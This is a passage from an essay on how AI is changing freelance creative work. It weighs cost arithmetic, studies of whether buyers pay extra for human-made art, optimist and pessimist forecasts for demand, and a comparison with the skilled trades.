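This jump matters to freelancers because it can make trying AI first cheaper for clients than hiring a person straight away. Suppose a client with a $200 project spends $20 trying AI, mostly on the time it takes to check the result, and hires a person if the AI fails. With a 2.5 percent success rate, the average cost is 20 + 0.975 × 200 = $215, which is more than the $200 for hiring a person straight away. With 41.3 percent, it is 20 + 0.587 × 200 = $137. Trying AI first saves money once the success rate passes 10 percent, which the best models did within about a year.

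Mazeika and colleagues excluded content writing from the index because AI could already do many of the projects, so the score understates what AI can do in the field that has lost the most. They also excluded performing arts, photography, teamwork, and anything that requires talking to the client or doing physical work, which makes AI look more capable than it is. Every project in the index also comes with complete instructions. Real clients often find out what they want by rejecting the first two versions, and the index doesn't test a designer's skill at helping them work it out.

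### Whether people will pay for a human maker

People rate a work lower when they think a machine made it. Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Robert Seamans ran 16 experiments with about 27,000 people between March 2023 and June 2024, and published the results in 2026. Participants read pieces written by ChatGPT, and some learned that AI was involved. Knowing this lowered their ratings by an average of 6.2 percent, according to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*. Telling readers that a person had collaborated with the AI didn't reliably help, and neither did making the AI seem more human.

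Music gets similar reactions. *When Music is Made by AI* (Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement, 2026) reports three studies with German-speaking participants, the largest with 2,000 people. Listeners generally couldn't tell AI songs from human ones. They liked the AI songs slightly more and valued them equally when they didn't know the source, but liked them less and would pay less when they did. In another study, described in Music Business Worldwide's *Listeners engage less deeply with music labeled as AI*, listeners heard pieces by composers like Beethoven and Debussy without being told who wrote them. The more strongly they believed a computer had composed a piece, the less likely they were to imagine a story while it played.

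People who prefer human-made creative work may not actually pay more for it. In the survey *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9 percent of respondents said they would. Abel and Johnson (2025) tested this in *AI Bias for Creative Writing* by giving 654 people the first half of a short story written by AI and telling some of them that a person had written it. To read the rest, participants had to give up part of their pay or do a dull transcription task. Those who thought the author was an AI rated the story lower, but they gave up as much money and time as the others to finish it.

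A short story on a screen may be a poor test, since people probably pay more for a human maker when they buy a painting for the living room or a concert ticket. Lewis's *Selling Advice* (2026), a roundup of research, includes a study in which going live increased people's enjoyment and sense of connection. Still, a small premium isn't enough to sustain routine work. If AI illustrations cost a dollar and human-made ones sold for 6 percent more, an illustrator would get $1.06.

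Buyers also have to know who made a work. In late 2024 a popular blog showed its readers 50 pictures, 26 of them made by AI, and asked which were made by people. The median score among more than 11,000 participants was 60 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reanalyzed the answers and found that people said their own favorite was human-made 77 percent of the time, while other participants said so of the same pictures 55 percent of the time. The two pictures most often chosen as favorites were both made by AI. Among those with the lowest opinion of AI art, at least a third chose an AI picture as their favorite and believed that a person had made it.

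The blog's readers aren't typical buyers, but if they can't tell which pictures are handmade, most shoppers can't either. A seller can therefore charge extra for human work without employing a human. Suppose buyers would pay $10 extra for a handmade picture, but half the pictures sold as handmade are fakes. Careful buyers who can't spot the fakes will pay only $5 extra, so honest artists lose half their premium. Artists who paint in front of an audience or sell to people who know them are much better off than those who sell to strangers online.

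### More creative work, or less

Optimists point to cheaper tools and bigger projects. They argue that one person with good tools can offer what used to take a studio, and that customers who could never afford a studio will hire that person. Chin and colleagues, who work for OpenAI and Upwork, expect a continuing role for people who deliver finished products. Job posts that involved AI offered fixed budgets about 52 percent higher than other posts in the same category and month. Creatives Unite's *The more commodified your job, the more likely AI can do it* finds translation, basic copywriting and simple graphic design hit hardest, but also cites growth reported by Upwork in contracts worth more than $1,000.

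OpenAI sells the tools and Upwork takes a cut when clients hire people, so both companies benefit if the optimists are right. The higher budgets may also just mean that clients with big projects are more likely to ask for AI skills.

Pessimists think AI is mainly a substitute for human workers. Hui and colleagues conclude that it may reduce overall demand for workers, including the most skilled. *From Producing to Validating* (2026) argues that falling prices leave freelancers less time to learn anything deeply, which further reduces what they can charge. Illustrators and translators have also relied on routine jobs to get good enough for the work that AI can't do yet. If beginners can't get those jobs, the supply of experts will eventually shrink, though the experts who remain might then earn more.

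Both sides could be right, because people can enjoy more creative work while fewer people are paid to make it. Sound film put thousands of American theater musicians out of work around 1930, although more people than ever were hearing music at the movies. If one designer with AI wins a $3,000 contract for work that used to be ten small jobs for ten people, Upwork's count of large contracts goes up and nine people have less work.

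Video is the best current case for the optimists, since its share of freelance posts has grown. But clients may be hiring people for video mainly because AI was bad at it until recently. A year ago, AI agents failed by handing in clips a few seconds long. Anthropic now advertises that its model makes animations and educational videos with sound. If video follows writing, its share of posts should start to fall in the next year or two.

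Feature films will probably take longer to automate, because a two-hour film has to keep its characters, voices and settings consistent and needs actors whom audiences want to see. Union bargaining also slows automation. After a strike of almost five months in 2023, Hollywood's screenwriters won a contract that bars studios from crediting AI as a writer or forcing writers to use it. Freelance illustrators have no union that could win similar terms from their clients.

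### Compared with the skilled trades

Automation reaches creative work much faster than it reaches the trades. A company that has trained a model can offer it to everyone with an Internet connection the same day, and job posts for writing fell by nearly a third within eight months. Robot electricians would have to get past the cost and licensing barriers that protect the trades, and driverless taxis needed about 20 years to get past similar ones. The gap could narrow, since Anthropic reports that its newest model scored 64.9 percent on a test of simulated robot tasks, up from 27.6 percent for the previous one. But the simulation leaves out conditions such as muddy crawl spaces, and each robot still has to be built.

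Mistakes are also less serious in creative work. A client who dislikes an AI-generated logo can generate another immediately, and nobody has to license illustrators or inspect posters.

The trades are therefore a safer bet than creative work for the next ten or fifteen years, but that could reverse later. Homeowners want safe wiring and don't much care who installs it, so once a cheap robot can do the job as well, little except the law will protect electricians. Some creative work could stay with people even after machines do it better, because audiences want a person to do it. Restrepo's theory also suggests this, since it includes crafts and design, but not building, among the work that people might keep.

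Chess is the clearest example. Computers have beaten world champions since 1997, and any phone can now do it, but millions of people still watch Magnus Carlsen play. Most professionals below the very top, though, earn their living by teaching. If illustration and music go the same way, a famous few will do well, a larger group will teach or perform for local audiences, and far fewer people than now will live on commissions.

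An 18-year-old who wants to write or draw can reduce the risk by not depending on it for money. Someone who writes novels in the evening while training as an electrician loses little if the novels never sell. An expensive degree in commercial illustration is much riskier, because the entry-level commissions that would pay it off are disappearing first.
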